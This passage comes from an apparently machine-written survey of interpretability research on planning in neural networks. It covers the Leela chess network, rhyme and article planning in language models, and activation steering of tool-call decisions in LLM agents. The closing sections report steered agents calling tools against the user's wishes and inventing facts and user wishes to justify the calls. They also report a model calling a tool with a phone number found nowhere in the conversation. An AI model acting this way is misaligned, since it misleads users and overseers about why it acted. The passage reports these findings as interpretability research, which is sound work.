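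Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the intermediate solution in a substantial share of these cases. The true share may be higher, since the information can take other routes. In the rest, a preference for checks and captures may have been enough, so the results don't show that the network found all 8,648 solutions by looking ahead.

### A late shift towards safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still led after the attention heads of the last layer had run, which leaves only that layer's MLP to overturn it. To find out what the late layers favour instead, Sandmann and colleagues used an older version of Stockfish, a chess engine that then scored positions with hand-written formulas for properties such as king safety. For each layer ℓ they computed how much its preferred moves change such a score c:

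Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

If a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10, a layer that assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20% has a king-safety preference of −30. A layer that assigns them 10% and 90% has a preference of +5. Over 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

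This shift could be a side effect of something else, so the researchers steered against it. They calculated the direction in layer 13's activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the other way by half their average length. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it. Pushing the activations in random directions worked much less well.

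The 71.7% is easy to over-interpret, because a more aggressive network will solve more puzzles of a kind in which the aggressive move is nearly always right, whether or not it had already found the solution. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover existing answers. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their threat scores were simply stand-ins for captures, checks and sacrifices. This explained part of the effect, but steering with the threat scores worked better than these features alone would predict.

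Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence for an override. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the middle layers changed little, and about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds came in the last layer. If steering worked by helping the network find solutions, the correct move should have gained probability in the middle layers. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening what the last layer does.

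Lin and colleagues report similar behavior in their newer network. In one position, it gave 28.8% to a queen move that mates at once and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced the lower figure for the mating move to features that overrate a defensive problem around a pawn on g2, and they describe the network's preference as conservative. But the pawn capture also gives check, so the case shows excessive caution about the mating move more than a preference for quiet moves.

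The training objective doesn't explain the override. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had generated the network's training data on each forgotten puzzle. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. They infer that the network learned a preference that is sensible in ordinary games and applied it where it doesn't fit. With search switched on, the engine usually corrects the mistake, finding the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of 8 positions and in 99.1% with 2,048.

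The last layer is still very useful. In a tournament between versions of the network that took their moves from different layers, the version that stopped at layer 13 had an Elo rating of 1670, while the full network had 2268. A player with a lead that large scores about 97% of the available points. Even on the difficult puzzles, stopping early would reduce the number solved. It would recover about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles (43.7%) but lose about 5,500 of the solved ones (23.3%).

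### Why finding the algorithm is not enough

Look-ahead is one of several influences on a move's score, and the network plays the move with the highest total score. Suppose only two moves are possible, a sacrifice and a quiet move, and look-ahead adds 2 to the sacrifice's score. The network still plays the quiet move if the other influences favor it by more than 2.

| | Sacrifice score | Quiet score | Probability of sacrifice | After removing look-ahead |
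|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other influences favour neither move | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Other influences favour the quiet move by 3 | 2 | 3 | 27% | 5% |

In both rows, removing look-ahead lowers the log odds of the sacrifice by 2. An experimenter who measured only this drop would find the same mechanism working equally well in a network that plays the sacrifice and in one that doesn't. Patching and ablation measure how much a part contributes, but to predict the move we also need to know what the other parts contribute in that position.

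A correct account of look-ahead can therefore explain why Leela gives the capture on f1 a probability of 5.8% instead of 1.0%, but not why the queen goes to c8. Explaining the queen's move has to include the preference for safety, and Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements that preference. They located most of the override and influenced it, but did not trace it through the weights the way Taufeeque and colleagues traced route-building in Sokoban.

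A wrong move also doesn't show that a network lacks the computation needed for the right one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found that a newer Leela network ranked the winning move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. They trained it further through self-play without search, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. Its accuracy on a suite of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, with almost no gain on puzzles where the original had given the solution a probability below about 5%. Some of the original network's failures therefore came from misranking moves that it already rated as plausible.

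Leela's output does not show that the position in a forgotten puzzle is won, though, so it would be misleading to say that the network knows the answer and declines to use it. In these positions, it predicts an average chance of winning of only 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the correct move is played. In the example, the predicted chance before the capture on f1 is 1.4%. This prediction also comes from the last layer, so the override may have affected it too.

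### Recognising patterns or searching?

All these measurements are compatible with Leela recognising patterns instead of searching. Strong human players recognise many sacrifices at sight, and the network may have learned thousands of such patterns. A pattern for "knight to g6, then rook mates on h4" would work only if a rook could reach h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it. It would also require attention between h4 and g6. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes the architecture of these networks, reports that a related model has features that respond to forks (one piece attacking two others) and pins (a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one), most strongly on the squares involved. Cruz's results partly fit this explanation, because the heads respond to particular arrangements of squares and treat checkmates differently. Cruz says that the experiments can't settle whether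 the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

The experiments do rule out the simplest account, in which Leela judges a move only by features of the current position and represents nothing about later moves. The rook heads matter at h4 while the rook is still on d4, and L12H12 carries information from move 5 as well as move 3 when the squares form the right pattern. We would not expect such reusable parts if the network had memorised a separate response for each tactic. By the definition given at the start, a pattern that contains the later rook move and uses it to raise the score of the knight move also counts as look-ahead. The disagreement is about how the network arrives at the later move.

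A search would generate alternatives, work out the opponent's replies and discard lines that fail. The Sokoban network does something like this with its routes. In Leela, nobody has shown a line being extended until it fails and then dropped, and the opponent's replies have no clear causal role. A stronger test would write a different third move into the activations and predict which first move the network then chooses. Cruz's work on two lines comes closest, but it mostly shows that disrupting one line favours the other. So far there is good evidence that Leela looks ahead along a few promising lines, but little evidence that it searches.

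The choice of positions limits even that conclusion. Jenner and colleagues kept about 2.5% of their puzzles and made no claim about the rest of chess. Their filters favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. In the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles, most effects were weaker, and zeroing the special weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the head's other weights.

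Skill at puzzles is also a poor measure of skill at chess. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network on puzzles alone. It made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points, which gives it an expected score of only about 18% against the original. Promising attacks often fail in games, but puzzle sets include only positions where they work. Because these sets leave out positions where a tempting sacrifice fails and the last layers are right to reject it, we can't use them to measure how often look-ahead decides the move in an ordinary game, or how often overriding it is a mistake.

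## Do language models choose words with a later word in view?

A language model outputs one token at a time. When it completes a rhyming couplet, it could add words that make sense and look for a rhyme only near the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme word first and write a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

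The researchers then changed these features at the line break and let the model write the line again. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, it wrote "a powerful habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model could end the line in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same changes at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

The features also influenced the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different transition that suited "habit". So the model chose these words to lead to a later word that it had already represented at the line break.

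To test how general this was, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases, though some lines were strained, such as one about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green". The 70% measures how well an injected word directs the line, not how often the model plans. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned a word, or their tool may have lacked a feature for it.

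### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen drew two conditions for planning from the rabbit example. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to output a certain word or concept at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to output words that prepare for that word or concept. Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would only be forward planning.

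A simpler case than poetry can meet both conditions. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", and a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In Qwen3 14B, features for accountants activate features that promote the word "accountant". Those features then activate others that promote "an", and the model outputs "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always answered "a". The share of the 105 "an" cases that a model got right rose steadily with size and passed 80% only at 14 billion weights.

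To test whether the noun features caused the choice, the researchers set them to zero in cases the models had got right. This lowered the probability of "an" but hardly affected "a", which the models choose by default. In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Multiplying random features by five didn't help.

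The "accountant" features might have raised the score for "an" directly, because the vector they write happens to resemble the one for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and the fivefold boost now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence passes through the intermediate features for the article.

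A model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, in which case choosing "an" would just be starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should continue "is 1". It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a unit, yet features for the number promoted "is" in a similar way. The smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

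The mechanism doesn't extend to every kind of agreement. For Spanish nouns, which take "el" or "la", the models had few features for the planned word, and changing those features had little effect. In ten Chinese sentences, where the noun determines which measure word comes before it, replacing one noun's features with another's produced the second noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that most affect their training loss.

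The model's forecast of the noun is easy to decode from its activations. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained probes on activations at the position where a model chooses between "a" and "an". In the late layers, the word after the article was among the probe's top five guesses about 90% of the time. The probe results show only that the forecast exists, and the evidence that the model uses it comes from the interventions on Qwen3.

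Hanna and Ameisen give an example of a forecast that a model apparently doesn't use. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. For some models, a probe on the prompt's last token could predict the animal fairly well. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to the other animal in less than 10% of cases.

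### Rhyming in open models

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for planning in couplets, with weaker results. Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, but its attribution graphs mostly showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two words too soon. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

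At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and added those for another. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words in the middle of the line changed too. To test whether these new words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the new line and had the model finish each one, still steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about as often from either line. The models met the first condition, but there was little evidence that they met the second.

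There were exceptions over short distances. Some graphs contained a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features to unrelated children's stories sometimes produced both the word and a suitable phrase around it. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent and contained the word with preceding words that fit it.

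In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reached a much more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. They made steering vectors between ten rhyme sounds, using 85 first lines for each sound, and added them at a single token near the end of the first line. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B (one of Google's open models) normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

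In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete what was left. Without the first line, the model had no reason to rhyme, so if it still chose a word with the intended sound more often than chance, the earlier words in the second line must have led towards it. All 23 models did this, and they chose words with the new rhyme at similar rates when the second line had been written under steering.

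The two studies used different tests, which may explain why their results on Qwen3 models seem to conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so a model could force the new rhyme onto almost any line, even one that did little to prepare for it. Maar and colleagues removed the need to rhyme, which makes their test more sensitive. However, they deleted only the last word, so a line that ended in "in the" could pass just because "night" is a likely next word.

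Open models may usually prepare a rhyme only over the last few words, which would explain both sets of results. Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four couplets from Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, which mainly affect the output towards the end of the line. The vector in their test may steer the line's topic as well as its rhyme, because many words that rhyme with "night", such as "light" and "bright", have related meanings.

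### The rhyme word or the line break?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned words appeared at the line break, but most of the steering by Maar and colleagues worked at the last word of the first line. That word is part of the input, so replacing "fright" with "fear" in the text would make any competent model choose a different rhyme, whether it planned or improvised. Changing the activations at "fright" in an early layer does much the same thing. It shows that the model uses the word, but not that it has worked out anything about the next line.

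Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Linear probes at the line break could read information about the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, and the signal generally grew with model size. The researchers then copied activations between runs on pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". After a successful patch, a couplet whose first line ended in "fright" finished with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

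| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B responded clearly to patching at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed when the information moved from the last word to the line break. Up to about layer 30, patching the last word redirected the rhyme. After that it had little effect, while patching the line break became effective and peaked at 63% in layer 33. Five attention heads carried most of the information between the two positions. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

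The difference between steering and patching doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Patching, like steering, inserts a state from outside, copied from another prompt, so it doesn't simply test whether the model uses its own plan. Ma and Rui also repeated their comparison with steering vectors in the largest model of each family and got the same pattern: steering at the line break worked in Gemma 3 27B and had no effect in the other two. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering there had a pronounced effect in only two of their models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2 9B.

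The two studies therefore agree on nearly all the measurements they share. They differ over what to call a model that stores the rhyme at the last word before the line break and uses it as it writes. Maar and colleagues call this planning if the stored rhyme also affects the words before the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call it conditioning on the rhyme word, and treat a shift of the information to the line break as the clearest evidence of planning. Their stricter standard excludes models that only retrieve information from the input, but it could miss a model that uses information stored at the rhyme word to prepare its line well.

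To see whether Gemma 3 27B relies on its own state at the line break, Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to it. The model still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well, as it did when they blocked the last word instead. It stopped doing well only when they blocked both, so either position can apparently compensate for the loss of the other. When the two positions hold conflicting information, as in Ma and Rui's late patches, the model usually follows the line break. It ordinarily seems to use both, so the line break is an important but not indispensable source of the rhyme.

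Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to replicate the Haiku result in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around" at each of the 31 positions in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.46. In Gemma, the effect was largest at the last position in 70% of 136 combinations of prompt and injected sound.

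In these prompts, the model outputs the rhyme word from the last position. Getting the model to output a word by adding that word's feature there is weak evidence of planning, because the model has no words left to write before the rhyme. It also fails Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, which requires a gap of at least two tokens. In July 2026, Jacopin revised the paper to say that the intervention site differs from the one in Haiku and that changes at the line break have no effect in these two models. The replication therefore confirms that the effect of such interventions can depend sharply on position, but it doesn't confirm that small models choose a rhyme before they begin the line.

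### A procedure for detecting plans

These studies used tasks in which the researchers knew where to look for a plan. Nainani, Watts and colleagues developed a procedure that can search any text a model has written for plans (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025). It finds the features that contribute to the next token and keeps those that also promote a later token. For each group of these features, it subtracts their contribution and has the model write the text again. It labels the group a plan if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears. If the features matter only immediately before the later token, it labels them improvisation.

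When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot, it answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nothing in the model met the criteria for a plan. Features for sounds like "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to select "habit" just before the model wrote it. The rhyme is good and fits the theme, so a reader could easily mistake it for a planned one.

The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. One was to write a Python program that sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. After naming the list, the model writes a comma, because the code must still specify which element to sort by. When the researchers suppressed the features that promoted "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

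Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the procedure labelled 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unlabelled. The version of the model without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it represented both the right continuation and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one made it produce the right formula. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans it could already form.

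Some of the 13 plans are doubtful, however. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the procedure traced the "2" in the factor (n+2) back to a feature active at the word "find" in the instructions. Activations at a word in these models depend only on that word and earlier ones, and "find" appears to come before the instructions named the numbers to compute, so the model couldn't yet have planned this formula. The feature may promote "2" for unrelated reasons, and suppressing it may have disrupted the program in some other way. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that features with several unrelated meanings can pass both tests.

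### How far ahead, and in which models?

In ordinary text, models hold little information about specific words more than a few tokens ahead. When Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in general text, the probes did no better at a distance of eight tokens than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it much better. Models seem to hold information about a distant word in advance when the text calls for one.

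*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar result in text that models write while working through a problem. Probes were less accurate at predicting tokens further ahead, especially on questions that depend on factual knowledge. They could predict further ahead only on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. As with the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, the models may not be planning at all on these tasks.

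Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training a probe for each prediction. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured how much the code A before an output reveals about the code B at a later point:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))]

This quantity is called mutual information. It is 1 bit if A and B each take two equally likely values and always match, and 0 if they are unrelated. In tasks with a simple artificial grammar, most of the information was about the next token, but in path-finding tasks, which require looking further ahead, it extended to later tokens. Training models to predict several tokens at once only slightly reduced their bias toward the next token.

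The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't write. This might mean that they weigh several options, but *Before the Choice* (2026) points out other explanations. A state may reveal the alternatives because it encodes the map on which they lie, or because the decoder has learned to reconstruct them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information to compare horizons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. It describes averages over many texts, not the cause of any one choice.

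Size helps models plan, though it doesn't guarantee that they plan far ahead. Qwen3 models get better at choosing "an" as they grow, and when the models with 4 and 8 billion weights fail, far fewer features for the noun are active than when they succeed. But Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break for its rhymes, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B does. The models also differ in training data and architecture, and nobody has isolated the cause. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion weights, so the results don't show how far ahead the largest models plan.

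Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan. During training, a model makes each prediction from the real preceding text, whatever it would have written itself. A model that wrongly favours "a" is penalised for that error, but it still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it doesn't have to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself would make it continue from its mistakes, and might therefore encourage more planning.

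### Is the planned word a goal?

"Rabbit" at the line break is a plan by the definition given at the start, because it is a represented future outcome that influences the present word. It is an end for the rest of the line, since the model uses "like a starving" to lead up to it, but it is also a means of completing the rhyme. "Rabbit" is therefore best described as a temporary subgoal. When the researchers suppressed it, the model used "habit" instead and kept the rhyme, which suggests that the requirement to rhyme persists when the planned word changes.

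The evidence suggests that most of the open models first represent the sound a line should end with and choose the specific word later. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 9B towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. This changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percentage points, compared with up to 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a rhyme sound worked better in both models.

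The "accountant" case is different because the noun mainly constrains the article. The article doesn't help the model reach "accountant" in the way that "like a starving" helps it reach "rabbit". Suppose a model expects the next noun to be "accountant" with probability 0.6, "auditor" with 0.2 and "bookkeeper" with 0.2. The best prediction for "an" is then 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Next-token training rewards this calculation, which requires the model to forecast the noun but not to try to bring it about.

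If the planned word were a goal, we would expect the model to pursue it despite obstacles. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by supplying the wrong article. The best models still produced the expected noun in 30% to 40% of cases, even though it no longer fitted the article. But when the researchers supplied the wrong verb in the sentences about animals, Qwen3 14B and 32B often changed the number to match it. After "there is", the models tended to write "1" even when the right answer was larger, so agreement with the previous word overrode the planned answer.

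Maar and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence that Gemma 3 27B plans a number before choosing the verb that precedes it. Asked how many of 7 keys are left after 4 are lost, the model normally answers "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of completions and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead wrote "is" for it, without steering, it never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number as well as the verb, as we would expect if the model plans the number first. But across all the questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time.

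None of these tests checks whether the model would reach the same word another way. For the couplet, an experimenter could leave the "rabbit" features unchanged and replace "like" with a word that doesn't introduce a comparison. A model whose goal is "rabbit" should find another phrase that leads to it, while a model whose goal is only to rhyme could just as well switch to "habit".

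## What makes a language-model agent call a tool?

A language-model agent can act on things outside its text by calling tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a program that sends email. Its prompt usually contains instructions about its role, a description of each tool, a template for writing a call, and the user's request. The model either replies in ordinary text or writes a call that names a tool and its arguments. If it writes a call, a program outside the model runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

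The model must decide whether to call a tool and which one to call. In some models, a single token determines whether the response is a tool call. When Qwen3 models answer without writing out their reasoning, they begin a tool call with a special marker and a direct reply with an ordinary word. Researchers can therefore study the decision by measuring the score the model assigns to the marker at the last position of the prompt.

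### A verb that changes the decision

An agent's prompt often contains hundreds of tokens, any of which might affect whether it calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore compared prompts that differed by only one verb. In prompts about programming tasks, Qwen3-8B often calls a tool when the user asks it to "write" a function, but replies in text when the user asks it to "discuss" one. The researchers built 500 such pairs, keeping only those in which the verb changed the decision. They used 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

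The researchers first copied activations from each "write" prompt into its "discuss" partner. In the early layers, copying the activations at the verb's position produced a tool call. In later layers, they had to copy those at the prompt's last position instead. At layer 24 of 36, this produced a call in every held-out pair. They then averaged the difference between the two prompts' activations at that layer and position to get a tool-call vector, μ.

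Adding μ to "discuss" prompts raised the marker's average score from 25.1 to 32.5, and the model called the tool every time. Subtracting μ from "write" prompts lowered the score from 32.3 to 24.8 and stopped every call. Adding or subtracting μ therefore reproduces the whole difference of about 7.2 between the two kinds of prompt.

These perfect rates partly reflect the choice of pairs, so tests on other tasks are more informative. In tests with web search, databases and email, the vector started and stopped every call when its length was adjusted for each task, while a random vector of the same length changed nothing. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting the original vector stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in seven models, though the one in IBM's Granite 3.3 8B transferred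 much less well.

The vector raises the marker's score both directly and through later components. Adding it makes three attention heads raise the score about as much as they do on "write" prompts, where they attend more to the call template. It also activates a feature in layer 34 that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions. Copying only that feature's activation from "write" prompts into "discuss" prompts produced a call 37% of the time.

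### A tendency to call that some requests suppress

Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of the tool-call marker. They found that the prompt already favours a call before the verb "write" has any effect, so the verb does not create the signal to call a tool.

| Parts of the prompt besides the request | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool descriptions and call template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
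| Role and call template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role and tool descriptions | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |

The template makes the model tend to call tools, and the tool descriptions make this tendency depend on the request. The model also needs to have a task before it calls a tool, since it made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions.

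Most of the tool-call vector forms in layers 20 to 23, mainly in the MLPs. When the researchers used transcoders to split the MLP outputs into features, the features that were more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on "write" prompts. Many of the "discuss" features oppose the tool-call vector, and the researchers labelled some as signs that a tool is unnecessary. Setting the five strongest suppressing features to zero made the model call a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts, up from none. Suppression is therefore a cause of the text replies, but these five features account for only part of it, and "write" also has some effect of its own.

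Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a direction for the same decision without using pairs of verbs in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They ranked questions by how likely the model was to call a tool, then subtracted the average activations for the lowest-ranked group from those for the highest-ranked group. Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its call rate from 7% to 82%, and subtracting it stopped all calls. Most of the added calls still went to the right tool: search for 100% of calls on factual questions, the calculator for 99% on arithmetic and Python for 90% on coding tasks. This is good evidence that the decision to call a tool is at least partly separate from the choice of tool.

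The decision must also depend on the rest of the activation, which varies with the question. When Chen and colleagues set the activation to the same high value along the direction for every question, Qwen3-4B called a tool only 16% of the time.

### Choosing between tools

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the second decision in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They averaged a model's activations at the last prompt token over two or three requests for each tool. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a vector that, when added to the model's activations, should steer its choice from the first tool to the second. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of 15 invented tools in eight models with 4 to 27 billion weights. Steering made the model write the intended tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with at most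 1% without steering.

Many failures were due to the tools' names. The main experiment changed only the last layer at a single position, so it could affect only the first token of the model's answer. Four tools had names beginning with "get", so a model steered from get_weather towards get_news wrote "get", as it would have anyway, and then completed the original name. Because of this limit, the experiment could not switch the model's choice of tool in 45 of the 210 pairs.

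Steering was less reliable with the names of real programming interfaces. On newly worded requests, the eight models switched to the intended tool in 31% to 53% of trials. In one collection, steering usually led models to choose an interface from the right group, but they chose the exact one only about a third of the time because the names in each group began with the same token.

Wu and colleagues tested whether steering does more than raise the score of a tool's name. They used the output weights to build a second vector that only raises that score, and compared it with the steering vector at each layer of three models. At the last layer, the second vector worked at least as well. In the middle layers, the steering vector changed the model's choice of tool more often. They then removed the part of the steering vector that pointed towards the tool names' output weights. In the middle layers,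 92% to 100% of the changes remained, but at the last layer almost none did. So the steering vector affects the choice of tool before the model scores the name.

It is less clear that the unsteered activations represent a choice. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the tool vectors did, so the vectors may mostly represent what the request is about. To test this, Wu and colleagues kept the request the same but reordered the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer. In Gemma 3 4B, the activations matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer given under the other order 75 times. In Qwen3 4B the two counts were equal, and in Llama 3.1 8B the difference was too small to pass the researchers' test.

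### Decisions that precede the reasoning

Many agents write a chain of thought before they act, a passage of reasoning text that often discusses whether a tool would help. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning produces the decision to call a tool. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of tool-calling problems.

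In one study, linear probes predicted from a model's activations whether it would eventually call a tool. Their accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, where chance is 0.5. Before the first word of reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and problem set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It fell early in the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time.

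A probe might succeed just by detecting whether the request matches the available tools. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also made a steering vector from the activations that precede the reasoning and tested it on 100 new problems in each condition. The table shows the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model | Problem set | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
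| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a vector for an unrelated decision, between true and false, changed none.

In one problem, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally reasoned that it couldn't play music and told the user so. Under steering, it noted the same mismatch but concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed in the 62 calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and they agreed on 58. In 53 of these 58, the reasoning included invented facts, argument values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

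An agent can therefore misstate why it acted. In the example, the researchers' vector caused the call, and the user had expressed no wish for a higher volume. This shows that a model can justify a choice that researchers caused, but not how often its stated reasons are wrong when no one intervenes.

The experiment also leaves open whether the reasoning text affects the decision to call a tool. The researchers kept adding the vector while the model reasoned and answered, so the vector could have influenced the decision at any point up to the call. The strongest steering induced calls on 62% of the When2Call problems when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, but on only 29% when it didn't. Part of the effect may come through the text, with each invented reason making the next step towards a call more likely. Steering may also have a larger effect when the model reasons simply because there are more tokens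 to steer. Adding the vector only before the first word of reasoning would help separate these explanations.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) generates many continuations from each step of a chain of thought and records how they end. Models were often uncertain at first and settled on an action as they reasoned, which is evidence that reasoning can settle a decision. An early probe can score well on average even if the model has not yet made some decisions, so the two results are compatible.

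Sometimes a model's action does not match its stated decision, even without any steering. *StateAlign* (2026) describes a case where Qwen3-8B ended its reasoning by deciding to ask the user for a phone number, but then called the tool with a number that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

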